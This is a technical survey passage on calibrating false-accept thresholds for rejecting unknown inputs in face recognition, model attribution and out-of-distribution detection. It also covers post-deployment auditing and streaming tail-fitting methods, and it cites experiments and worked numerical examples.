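### Known inputs among the calibration unknowns

Labelling errors, such as a few enrolled people filed as strangers, can also make a calibration set differ from deployment. Bashari and colleagues study this problem with the roles reversed, so their "inliers" correspond to unknown inputs here. They prove that the error rate stays within the target if the mislabelled inputs pass the threshold more often than the target rate, as they will with any reasonably accurate classifier. In their experiments on nine data sets, such errors usually made the test too strict.

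Suppose 5 of 100,000 calibration queries labeled as strangers are actually enrolled and have the five highest scores. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the conformal rule lets nine calibration queries pass, but only four are real strangers. The average false-accept rate is then about half the target, so the system rejects more known inputs than necessary.

Bashari and colleagues recommend that someone check the highest-scoring items by hand and remove only the confirmed errors. If the operator instead deletes the top ten automatically, this removes five real strangers along with the five errors and raises the false-accept rate to about 1.4 times the target. Those five strangers are the ones who most resemble enrolled people, so they matter most when setting a strict threshold.

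### Scores that move with image quality

Image quality can drop even when the people stay the same. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how far this moves the best threshold. They searched nine galleries using police-style portraits of 2,123 people, with and without each person's own photographs enrolled. They repeated the searches with a blurred version of each portrait and with versions reduced to 18 × 18 and 14 × 14 pixels, giving 36 combinations of gallery and image quality.

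The threshold at which the two error rates are equal ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across combinations of gallery and image quality. Image quality accounts for most of this variation, since the average threshold over galleries fell from 0.488 for the original portraits to 0.316 for the smallest images. For original portraits, enrolling four photographs of each person instead of one raised the threshold from 0.455 to 0.519, and enrolling 12,500 people instead of 2,500 raised it from 0.472 to 0.495.

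They then applied a single threshold everywhere, 0.495, which was the best value for original portraits in one gallery. They compared it with an oracle that uses the best threshold for each combination, and with *rank-1 consensus*, which has no threshold. Rank-1 consensus runs the search with ten separately trained networks and accepts the query only if all ten rank the same person first.

The table shows results for a gallery of 12,926 people with two photographs each. In each cell, the first figure is the share of enrolled people accepted and the second is the share of strangers accepted.

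| Portraits | Fixed threshold | Oracle threshold | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 100% / 6.1% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% / 0.0% | 89.5% / 10.8% | 84.2% / 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% / 0.0% | 64.4% / 34.9% | 33.0% / 1.6% |

The fixed threshold wrongly rejected enrolled people rather than accepting strangers, because poor images lowered everyone's scores. A threshold calibrated on poor images would probably have the opposite problem with good ones, accepting too many strangers. The oracle's threshold for the smallest images in this gallery is 0.322, which already accepts a third of strangers at that quality.

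Consensus is more stable than a fixed threshold, and when it accepted someone, it named the right person 97% to 100% of the time. But across all 36 combinations it accepted about 2% to 8% of strangers, far above 1 in 10,000. Some strangers seem to have one look-alike that every network selects, since ten networks choosing independently among 12,926 people would almost never all agree on the same wrong one. The networks share an architecture, training set and objective, and differ only in their random starting weights. With one photograph per person and original portraits, the share of strangers accepted was 35% with two networks, 15% with four and 6% with ten, so adding more networks of the same kind looks like a slow way to reach a strict rate.

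Pangelinan and colleagues used photographs of Black men only, and the blur and shrinking were artificial. They also consider it an open question whether consensus would still work in galleries of millions, where each stranger has more potential look-alikes.

### What known data can and cannot teach

A more ambitious goal is a classifier that learns only from known inputs and rejects all others. *Learnability theory* addresses when this is possible. In the usual formulation, the learner is given random known inputs and a list of possible pairs of distributions, but is not told which pair is the real one. Each pair contains one distribution for known inputs and one for unknown inputs. Unknown inputs are learnable if, for every pair on the list, enough known examples bring the classifier's average error close to the best achievable.

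*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned in several settings, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning it in some practical ones. If known and unknown inputs can look identical, no classifier can separate them perfectly. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves an earlier conjecture by showing that ruling out any overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Any finite set of known examples is compatible with infinitely many pairs of known and unknown distributions, and an input that is known under one pair may be unknown under another.

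Stronger restrictions make learning possible. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one sample size works for every pair on the list, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the required size depends on the pair. In the non-uniform case, the learner still stops after finitely many examples, but nobody can know in advance how many.

| Restriction | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
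|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap of more than a fixed distance τ separates them | yes | yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and known or unknown inputs have a smooth density | yes | yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| No overlap, convex known region, and known inputs have a density | yes | no |

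Their general method accepts an input only if it is known under every pair compatible with the training examples. When known and unknown inputs are more than τ apart, the method accepts only inputs within τ of a training example. The false-accept rate is then exactly zero, and the false-reject rate falls as training examples fill the known region. A smooth density also helps, because it prevents unknown inputs from concentrating in tiny pockets between known ones.

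They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. No single sample size is enough for every case if, for arbitrarily large sets of points, every division into known and unknown is possible and the probabilities within the two regions can take any values.

These guarantees are hard to use for setting a threshold. The operator has to know τ but cannot learn it from known data. The number of examples needed to cover the known region with neighbourhoods of radius τ can also grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties. That may well be true when an animal classifier is given photographs of textures, but a gap of known width between an enrolled person and their twin is much less plausible.

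Calibrating on unknown inputs relies on exchangeability instead. This allows known and unknown inputs to overlap, though some errors will result, but it gives no protection against kinds of input missing from the sample.

### New models in attribution

Model attribution systems receive new kinds of unknown input whenever a developer releases a new model. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network to identify which generator made an image, using low-level traces in the pixels. They trained it on 17 of 27 generators, treated the other 10 as unknown, and repeated this with five random splits. The network identified the correct generator for 95.8% of images from known generators.

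For open-set use, an image was rejected if its highest softmax probability fell below the threshold that 95% of known images pass. The average AUROC was 0.896, but it varied greatly between generators.

| Generator held out of training | Images accepted as a known generator |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4% |
| Midjourney 7 | 31% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 51% |
| SDXL | 59% |
| Grok-2 | 87% |
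| DALL·E 3 | 97% |
| Midjourney 6 | 97% |

An operator who tested this threshold on Imagen 4 would have measured a false-accept rate of 1%, and then accepted nearly everything from DALL·E 3. Some of the failures obviously occurred because a related generator was known. Midjourney 7 was known when Midjourney 6 was not, and most modified versions of SDXL were hard to reject while their relatives remained known. But DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 are each the only member of their family in the collection, so an operator could not have predicted their results this way. The figure for Midjourney 6 comes from a single division, while the figure for DALL·E 3 is an average over two divisions and the one for Grok-2 is an average over three.

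Raising the threshold would not easily fix this, because the network assigned images from these three generators to a known one with high confidence.

Identifying language models poses a similar problem. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model from its answers to 20 fixed prompts, with four answers to each. It turns the answers into vectors and chooses the enrolled model whose distribution of vectors is nearest. However, sampling settings also change the answers. In the paper's measurements, lowering the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's distribution slightly further than the average distance between two models of the same family. A distance threshold that tolerates such changes in known models will also accept many unseen models from the same families.

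They tested rejection on 30 models, with 24 enrolled and 6 unknown in each of five rounds. They compared a plain distance threshold with a learned gate, a small classifier that also uses the runner-up's distance and how well the prompts agree. To train the gate without any outside models, they removed enrolled models from the gallery one or a few at a time and treated them as unknown.

| Target share of known queries accepted | Unknown accepted, distance | Unknown accepted, gate | Known rejected, gate |
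|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83.5% | 52.2% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 75.8% | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 65.8% | 18.3% | 15.5% |

The gate is a clear improvement, which suggests that leaving out known classes can produce useful surrogate unknowns. But even at the strictest setting, it accepts nearly one in five unknown queries.

Neither experiment could have established a very low false-accept rate for new models, however good the results, because the sample size for a claim about unreleased models is the number of independent models tested, not the number of images or answers. If a detector never accepted any of 30 unknown models, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence that it would ever accept fewer than about 10% of new models, assuming they resembled a random draw from the same population. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent models with none accepted.

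### Synthetic faces as surrogates

When face images of real unknown people are hard to collect, an operator might use synthetic ones instead. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) tests this approach for border control. The European Union's Entry/Exit System compares travellers' faces with their documents. The rules set accuracy targets for the central system but do not specify how member states should choose their own thresholds, and privacy law limits access to real calibration data.

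Apila used one face-recognition network and two synthetic face collections, FLUXSyn-ID with 14,889 invented people and Syn-Multi-PIE with 10,000. For each collection, he used 100 million pairs of different people to set thresholds that control the false match rate (FMR) of single comparisons. The table shows the results of applying the FLUXSyn-ID thresholds to Syn-Multi-PIE.

| Target FMR | Measured FMR | Measured ÷ target |
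|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.39% | 24 |
| 0.05% | 1.56% | 31 |
| 0.01% | 0.574% | 57 |
| 0.005% | 0.370% | 74 |
| 0.001% | 0.132% | 132 |

Thresholds for stricter false-accept targets transferred worse. About 1,000 of the 100 million calibration pairs lie above the threshold for 0.001%, so a shortage of calibration pairs cannot explain an error of this size. The similarity scores in the two collections have different tails. Different people in Syn-Multi-PIE have an average similarity of 0.199, compared with 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID.

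Thresholds set on FLUXSyn-ID and Syn-Multi-PIE were too strict for real faces, where the average similarity between different people is only 0.015. The FLUXSyn-ID threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% produced an FMR of 0.0007% on Color FERET, a set of controlled portraits, and 0.0005% on CFPW, which has more varied photographs. That threshold rejected almost no genuine pairs on Color FERET. The Syn-Multi-PIE threshold for an FMR of 0.001% rejected 5.9% of genuine pairs on Color FERET and 67.6% on CFPW.

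Apila concludes that synthetic faces are useful for preliminary calibration but that final thresholds need representative real data. The experiments cover only one network, but they show that calibrating on synthetic faces can make the threshold too strict or too loose, and an operator without real data would not know which.

Pooling the two collections doesn't solve the problem. The pooled threshold for an FMR of 0.1% is 0.567, but the FMR within Syn-Multi-PIE was 0.574% even at a slightly higher threshold of 0.570. At the pooled threshold, that group's FMR is therefore at least 5.7 times the target. The pooled FMR is still 0.1% because the other pairs bring the average down.

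### Inputs chosen to be accepted

Calibrating on a random sample gives no protection against someone who selects an input because it passes. At a false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000, a person who can test photographs of 300,000 random strangers has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the system accepts. If the system always gives the same image the same score, it will accept that photograph every time. The false-accept rate for random strangers is still 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't measure this attacker's chance of being accepted.

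One practical example is a morph, a blend of two people's photographs that resembles both and could let them share one passport. Apila compared 2,175 morphs with both of the people behind each one. With the FLUXSyn-ID threshold for a 0.001% false-accept rate, the system accepted 56% of morphs as the person they resembled more and 2.5% as the other. At the same threshold, fewer than 2 in a million random pairs of real faces matched. The stricter Syn-Multi-PIE threshold reduced the morph acceptance rates to 21% and 0.2%, but it also rejected more genuine matches, as described above.

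Livne and colleagues leave deliberate evasion of their attribution network for future work, but one of their experiments suggests how someone might forge an image's source. They took the fine texture of a picture from one generator and added it to a real photograph, a plain grey field or another generator's picture. As they strengthened the texture, the network increasingly attributed the resulting image to the generator the texture came from. The network in this experiment had no rejection threshold, so the result does not show how many such images a deployed system would accept.

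A higher threshold can make attacks harder, as it did for morphs. Hiding the scores and limiting the number of attempts also help. But an operator who wants an error rate for attacks has to test specific attacks and report the results separately, because the rate depends on what the attacker knows and can try.

### Calibrating for the worst group

*Worst-group calibration*, the method suggested earlier for mixed populations, calibrates on each type separately and uses the highest threshold. It also works when the future shares of the types are uncertain, because it needs no estimate of the mix and no correction when the mix changes.

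Using the highest of the group thresholds also needs no statistical correction for the number of groups. Suppose the operator calibrates each group with 95% confidence. If the final threshold is too low for any group, it is also too low for the hardest group, the one whose ideal threshold is highest. That can happen only if the hardest group's own calibration failed, which has a probability of at most 5%. The total amount of data needed still grows with the number of groups. For a target false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000 and no assumption about the tail, ten groups need about 30,000 independent queries each.

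The greater harm is usually the rejection of known inputs. For the look-alikes at the start of this section, we assume that all scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean score is 0 for ordinary unknowns, 4.26 for look-alikes and 7 for known inputs. The table shows the threshold that keeps the false-accept rate at 1 in 100,000 for different assumed shares of look-alikes.

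| Look-alikes among unknown queries | Threshold | Known inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.26 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.55 | 7.3% |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 6.59 | 34% |
| Any share | 8.53 | 94% |

Full worst-group calibration makes this system almost useless, because it sets the threshold as if every unknown query were a look-alike. Assuming a maximum share of look-alikes is a reasonable compromise if the operator can justify that maximum. For example, siblings of enrolled people might make up most of the unenrolled people at a family's front door but very few of those at an airport.

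In Apila's data, the two synthetic thresholds for an FMR of 0.001% are 0.630 and 0.725. Using the higher one raises the share of genuine pairs rejected on Color FERET from 0.2% to 5.9%. The lower threshold already kept the FMR on those portraits below 2 in a million, so the extra rejections protect only against populations whose faces are as similar to one another as those in Syn-Multi-PIE. Whether they are worth it depends on how likely such a population is and how much harm a false accept would do.

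When the type of input can be identified from the query, setting a separate threshold for each type rejects fewer known inputs than applying one high threshold to everyone. For example, an operator could measure the sharpness of a face image and apply a threshold calibrated on images of similar sharpness. Pangelinan and colleagues consider it infeasible to recalibrate for every combination of quality, gallery and demographic group. A few broad quality levels might still be manageable, although real images combine blur, pose and poor lighting in ways that their controlled tests did not cover.

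Worst-group calibration protects only against the groups on the operator's list, so the list should contain the hardest plausible unknowns. The threshold PostMax set using easy surrogates transferred poorly to hard unknowns, and even COVE could exceed its guaranteed rate on new product categories. Siblings and modified versions of enrolled models are good candidates, as are known classes left out of training. A list based on these relationships would still have missed DALL·E 3 and Grok-2, which is one reason to keep monitoring false accepts after deployment.

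## How can the false-accept rate be checked and corrected after deployment?

A false accept looks like any other accepted query until someone reviews it, and when false accepts are rare, reviews find very few. Consider a service that receives ten million queries a day. If 1% of them are unknown and the system accepts 1 in 10,000 of those, it makes ten false accepts a day. If it also accepts 90% of known queries, it accepts about 8.9 million of them a day. Auditing a random 1% of all accepted queries then takes about 89,000 reviews a day and finds, on average, one false accept every ten days.

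Reviewers' mistakes can easily overwhelm this result. If they mistake 1 in 10,000 genuine accepts for a false one, they wrongly report about nine false accepts a day. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported case.

Calculating the false-accept rate also requires the number of unknown queries, which is much easier to estimate. In this service, about 9% of rejected queries are unknown, so labelling 10,000 random rejections gives the total to within a few percent.

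### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

An audit finds more false accepts if it concentrates on scores just above the threshold. With the exponential tail of the earlier worked example (scale 0.03), 90% of false accepts score within 0.07 of the threshold. If only 1% of genuine accepts fall in this band, the operator can review half of the band and 0.5% of the accepted queries above it. This again takes about 89,000 reviews a day but finds 4.5 false accepts a day instead of 0.1.

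A raw count from this audit would overrepresent the band. The operator corrects for this by weighting each false accept found by 1/π, where π is its probability of being reviewed, so one from the band counts as 2 and one from above it counts as 200. Each false accept adds 1/π to the count with probability π and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The weighted count is therefore unbiased for any set of review probabilities, provided that none is zero and the operator records them.

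With 300 false accepts expected over 30 days, the standard error of the estimate is 173 for the uniform audit and 81 for the weighted one. Most of the weighted audit's error comes from the few false accepts above the band. Skipping that region would make the estimate look more precise, but the audit would miss any new kind of unknown input that scores very high, as images from DALL·E 3 did in the attribution experiment.

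Rejected queries can reveal a rise in the false-accept rate sooner than the false accepts themselves. In the worked example, 2% of unknown queries score above the tail cut-off of 0.60, but only 1 in 100,000 reaches the threshold of 0.828. If a new camera raises every unknown score by 0.01, both rates rise by about 40%. With 100,000 unknown queries a day, the number above the cut-off rises from 2,000 to about 2,800, and a modest sample of labelled rejections would reveal this within days. False accepts rise from 1 to 1.4 a day, which would take about a month to notice even if reviewers found every one.

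### Updating the threshold from human feedback

Vishwakarma and colleagues turn reviews into an automatic rule for the threshold. Their system works as follows:

1. Start with the threshold at its maximum, so that an expert reviews every query.
2. For each new query, ask the expert for a label if the system rejects it. If the system accepts it, ask with a fixed probability p.
3. Estimate the false-accept rate at every candidate threshold from the queries that the expert labelled unknown. Those found by random review count 1/p times.
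4. Add a safety margin to each estimate.
5. Move to the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most the target α, and return to step 2.

For step 4, the proof uses a confidence margin that holds at all times and for all candidate thresholds simultaneously. An ordinary confidence bound is not enough, because the system recalculates the threshold after every query and would eventually act on an estimate that is too low by chance. The threshold also determines which queries get labels, so the labelled data are not independent. If the unknown population does not change, the false-accept rate stays within the target with high probability after an initial period.

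The experiments used a target false-accept rate of 5% and p = 0.2, with simulated scores and image collections from OpenOOD. A fixed threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs gave a false-accept rate far above the target, and the adaptive rule without a margin also exceeded it. With the margin, the rate stayed below 5% as long as the unknown inputs did not change.

However, the margin in these experiments was smaller than the one in the proof. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose its constants by simulating coin tosses. With N labelled unknown queries and none yet from random review, it is

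0.5 × √{[ln ln(0.75N) + ln 5] / N}.

The system cannot accept any input until the margin falls below α. In the simulations, this took about 350 unknown queries, whether they made up 2.5% or 20% of the traffic. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, the margin used in the proof would require about 17,000 unknown queries.

Stricter targets make the wait impractical, because the margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N and doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. The table shows the formula's results for other targets alongside those from the rule of three.

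| Target | Unknown queries before the first accept | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 330 | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.2 trillion | 3 million |

If 1% of traffic is unknown, a target of 1 in 10,000 would require experts to label 11 billion queries before the system accepted its first. Random review at p = 0.2 would then add 1.8 million reviews a day in the service described above.

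A few planned checks would need far less data than continuous updating. An operator who labels every query during a trial period could apply the order-statistic rule on ten dates fixed in advance, with 99.5% confidence each time. The risk that any of the ten thresholds is too low is then at most 5%. The rule needs about 53,000 unknown queries to produce its first usable threshold for a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000.

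To handle changes in the unknown population, Vishwakarma and colleagues use only the most recent labelled unknown queries. They declare a change when the estimated false-accept rate minus the margin exceeds the target, and can then restart with the threshold at its maximum. In their tests, a window of 5,000 queries detected the change sooner than one of 10,000 but kept the threshold further from the best value. Neither window would work at a target of 1 in 10,000. Even with 10,000 queries, the margin is about one percentage point, so they would declare a change only when the estimated rate was about a hundred times the target.

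*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method by also retraining the score. A small network learns to separate known images from the unknown ones that experts have found, and the system then recalculates the threshold. With small colour photographs as the known inputs and a 5% target, the share of known inputs that were accepted eventually rose by more than 40% compared with a fixed score. But when the unknown inputs changed, false accepts temporarily rose more than with the fixed score, because the network had specialised in the old ones.

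Retraining complicates calibration because a network tends to give lower scores to the unknown inputs it trained on than to new ones. The guarantee from Yamada and colleagues therefore covers a variant that calibrates each new score only on unknown inputs collected after its training, and uses the old score until calibration is finished. Their experiments do not test this variant, because they calibrate on the training inputs and use the smaller margin. The experiments retrain after every 100 to 1,000 new unknown inputs. At a target false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed variant would need at least 30,000 new unknown inputs after each retraining before it could use the new score.

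### Refitting the tail as scores arrive

Streaming tail methods avoid most of the labelling. The best known are SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold) and its variant DSPOT, both from 2017. They come from anomaly detection, where a high score raises an alarm. SPOT fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to an initial batch and calculates an alarm threshold t above the tail cut-off u. *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) describes how it treats each new score:

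- below u, the score is normal;
- between u and t, the score joins the excesses and changes the fit;
- above t, the score raises an alarm and stays out of the fit.

DSPOT first subtracts a moving average of recent normal values. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) notes that this only slightly relaxes the assumption that the distribution stays fixed.

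*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a later application of SPOT, multiplies SPOT's threshold by a further factor. In the worked example, a factor of 1.1 would lower the fitted rate about sixteenfold, so the tail probability given to SPOT would no longer match the fitted rate at the threshold in use.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) refits its tail model to the top 2% of scores in each time window, requires at least 30 excesses, and limits each change in the threshold to 5%. It moves the threshold only a twentieth of the way towards each new estimate, so after a sudden change the threshold takes 14 windows to move halfway to its new level. The target tail probability is 1%, so in a window with 30 excesses, which contains about 1,500 scores, 15 scores should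 exceed the threshold. The method therefore hardly extrapolates beyond the observed scores.

To set a rejection threshold this way, an operator has to treat unknown queries as the normal data and known queries, which score above t, as the anomalies. *DeepHYDRA* (2024), which detects faults in computing systems, starts SPOT on data known to be free of anomalies. The operator would therefore start it on a batch of queries confirmed to be unknown, not on unlabelled traffic, because known queries fill the upper tail of that traffic's scores.

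In the earlier example with normal scores, unknown scores have a mean of 0 and known scores a mean of 4. The correct threshold for a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000 is 3.72, which rejects 39% of known inputs. Setting the threshold at the level that 1 in 10,000 of *all* queries exceed raises it to 5.28 if just 1 in 1,000 queries is known, and the system then rejects 90% of known inputs. If 99% of queries are known, the threshold rises to 7.7 and the system rejects almost every input.

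Starting from a clean batch helps because SPOT then leaves scores above t out of the fit. But if t is too low, or a new kind of unknown input scores above it, this rule also hides the false accepts, because SPOT treats them as known queries and leaves them out of the fit.

DSPOT's moving average can also shift when the share of known queries changes, even if the unknown inputs stay the same. Suppose the threshold is correct when 20% of queries are known, and that share then falls to 1%. The average of the scores below the threshold falls by about 0.26, because fewer rejected queries are known. If the fitted tail stays the same, DSPOT lowers the threshold by the same amount, and the false-accept rate rises to 2.7 times the target. An operator can avoid these problems by refitting only on queries that reviewers have labelled unknown, with the same weights as in the audit.

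### A separate threshold for each class

If the system rejects too many known inputs after recalibration, the operator can change the decision rule, for example by setting a separate threshold for each class or person. Few strangers resemble someone with an unusual face, so that person's threshold can be looser without causing more false accepts.

Each threshold then relies on less data. In Arandelović's face experiment, each of the 100 people had distances to only 99 others. For targets below 1 in 99, the purely data-driven method interpolated between zero and the smallest of these distances. At the earlier 0.05% target, it set the limit at about a twentieth of the smallest distance, so it let through almost no false claims. Even at a 0.5% target, it let through only 0.02% of them, while a single threshold for everyone let through 1.52%.

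A search over many classes requires a lower false-accept rate for each class. With 1,000 classes, the union bound guarantees an overall rate below 1 in 10,000 if the rate per class averages less than 1 in 10 million. Confirming that rate for one class takes 30 million unknown queries without a false accept. The same queries can be used to test every class, but that is still a thousand times as many as it takes to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single threshold.

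A compromise that needs fewer queries is to rescale the scores. For each class, the operator subtracts the average score for unknown inputs and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. A few hundred queries can estimate both fairly well. Setting a single threshold on the highest rescaled score then takes the usual 30,000 queries, separate from those used for rescaling.

### A margin over the second-best match

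A query that resembles several classes almost equally may belong to none of them. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) tested a rule based on this idea with 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, many of them from series in a single style. To create unknown queries, he removed all photographs of a statue from the gallery and searched for that statue. He compared a threshold on the highest cosine similarity with a threshold on the *margin*, the difference between the scores of the best and second-best statues.

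The table shows the share of unknown queries accepted when the system accepts 90% of known ones.

| Network | Highest similarity | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| DINOv2 | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| CLIP | 67.4% | 59.1% |

The margin helped with all four networks, and more with the stronger ones. The false-accept rates are still high, and the 306 statues were too few to confirm a low one. Even if the system had never accepted a photograph of any removed statue, the 95% upper bound on the share of new statues it would ever accept would be about 1%. Kargın also points out that the 90% of known queries accepted include some that the system matched to the wrong statue.

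The rule has two predictable weaknesses. If an unknown input resembles exactly one class in the gallery, its margin is large and the system accepts it. If a known input belongs to a class that closely resembles another in the gallery, its margin is small and the system may reject it. In one photograph of pillar dwarves, the correct group's score was higher than a similar group's only in the third decimal place.

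The margin depends on the whole gallery, so adding one entry can raise or lower it, and the operator has to recalibrate with full searches. It is safer to keep the original threshold on the highest score and also require a minimum margin. The extra condition can only remove accepts, so any bound on the false-accept rate at the original threshold still holds.

### A second check

When a query must pass two checks, the combined false-accept rate is the first check's rate multiplied by the second's rate among unknown queries that passed the first. Those queries are the hardest to recognize as unknown. Two checks that each accept 1 in 1,000 unknown queries would both accept just 1 in a million only if their errors were independent.

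For example, suppose 1% of strangers resemble an enrolled person, and each check accepts a tenth of these look-alikes and no other strangers. Each check then has a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 10,000 strangers pass both, a hundred times the product of the two rates. This happens even though the checks make independent errors for any given look-alike. Without further information, the only safe upper limit on the joint rate is the lower of the two rates. Shared errors were measured in Rank-1 consensus, where ten separately trained networks still agreed on the same wrong person for a few percent of strangers.

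Shared components also cause joint errors. Discussing monitors for physical systems such as vehicles, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) warn in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* that separate models may share sensors, preprocessing, hardware, training data and tools, and that a safety case has to analyse failures from these common causes. Two face-recognition networks that receive the same blurred photograph have this problem. A fingerprint check would be more independent and could also tell identical twins apart.

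Checks that use the same photograph differently fall in between. Kargın compared small details in the query with those in photographs of the ten highest-ranked statues. When the gallery contained no photographs by the query's photographer, this raised the share of queries with the right statue in first place from 81.8% to 85.5% for DINOv2. Comparing details for only the 30% of queries with the smallest margins raised it to 85.3%. He tested the method for ranking known statues, not for rejecting unknown ones, so its effect on false accepts is unclear.

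To measure the joint rate, an operator can run the second check on every unknown query that passes the first. If 300 of 300,000 unknown queries pass the first check and none passes the second, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the joint rate. The second check runs on only 300 queries, but the operator still has to collect all 300,000.

### What a deployment record should state

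A threshold is hard to audit if nobody recorded how it was set. Spotorno and colleagues propose a protocol for tail-based thresholds that covers much of what should be recorded. It compares several cut-offs, carries the uncertainty in the fitted parameters through to the threshold, allows for dependent scores, and tests the final threshold once on untouched data. They also warn against using a standard goodness-of-fit test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) without accounting for the fit having been made on the same data.

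The table shows what a record might look like for the worked example, with invented details where the example has none.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unknown population | Adult visitors to one office building, photographed by the entrance camera; no relatives of staff |
| Independent sources | 10,000 strangers, one photograph each |
| Gallery | 50,000 people, one photograph each |
| Target and threshold | 1 in 100,000; t = 0.907 (95% upper limit) |
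| Tail cut-off u | 0.60, with 2.0% of scores above it (1.7% to 2.3%) |
| Shape ξ | 0.00 (−0.14 to 0.14) |
| Held-out test | 20,000 other strangers: 23 above 0.690, where the fit predicts 20; none above 0.907 |
| Recalibration | New camera or network; gallery above 55,000; or more than 150 of 5,000 labelled unknown queries above 0.60 |

The first row shows that the threshold is unsupported for siblings of staff. The held-out test supports the fit at 1 in 1,000, but by itself it only bounds the false-accept rate at a threshold of 0.907 to 1.5 in 10,000 (the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero errors). Any claim of 1 in 100,000 therefore depends on the tail model, and the record should also list the thresholds that other reasonable cut-offs would give.

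The recalibration rule should use numbers that the operator can observe. The fit predicts that about 100 of 5,000 unknown queries (2%) will score above 0.60, and an alarm limit of 150 allows for chance and for uncertainty in the 2% estimate. Waiting for false accepts would be too slow, since 5,000 unknown queries at the target rate have only a 5% chance of producing one. The record should also include what the system does between the alarm and the new threshold, such as sending every accepted query to a person.
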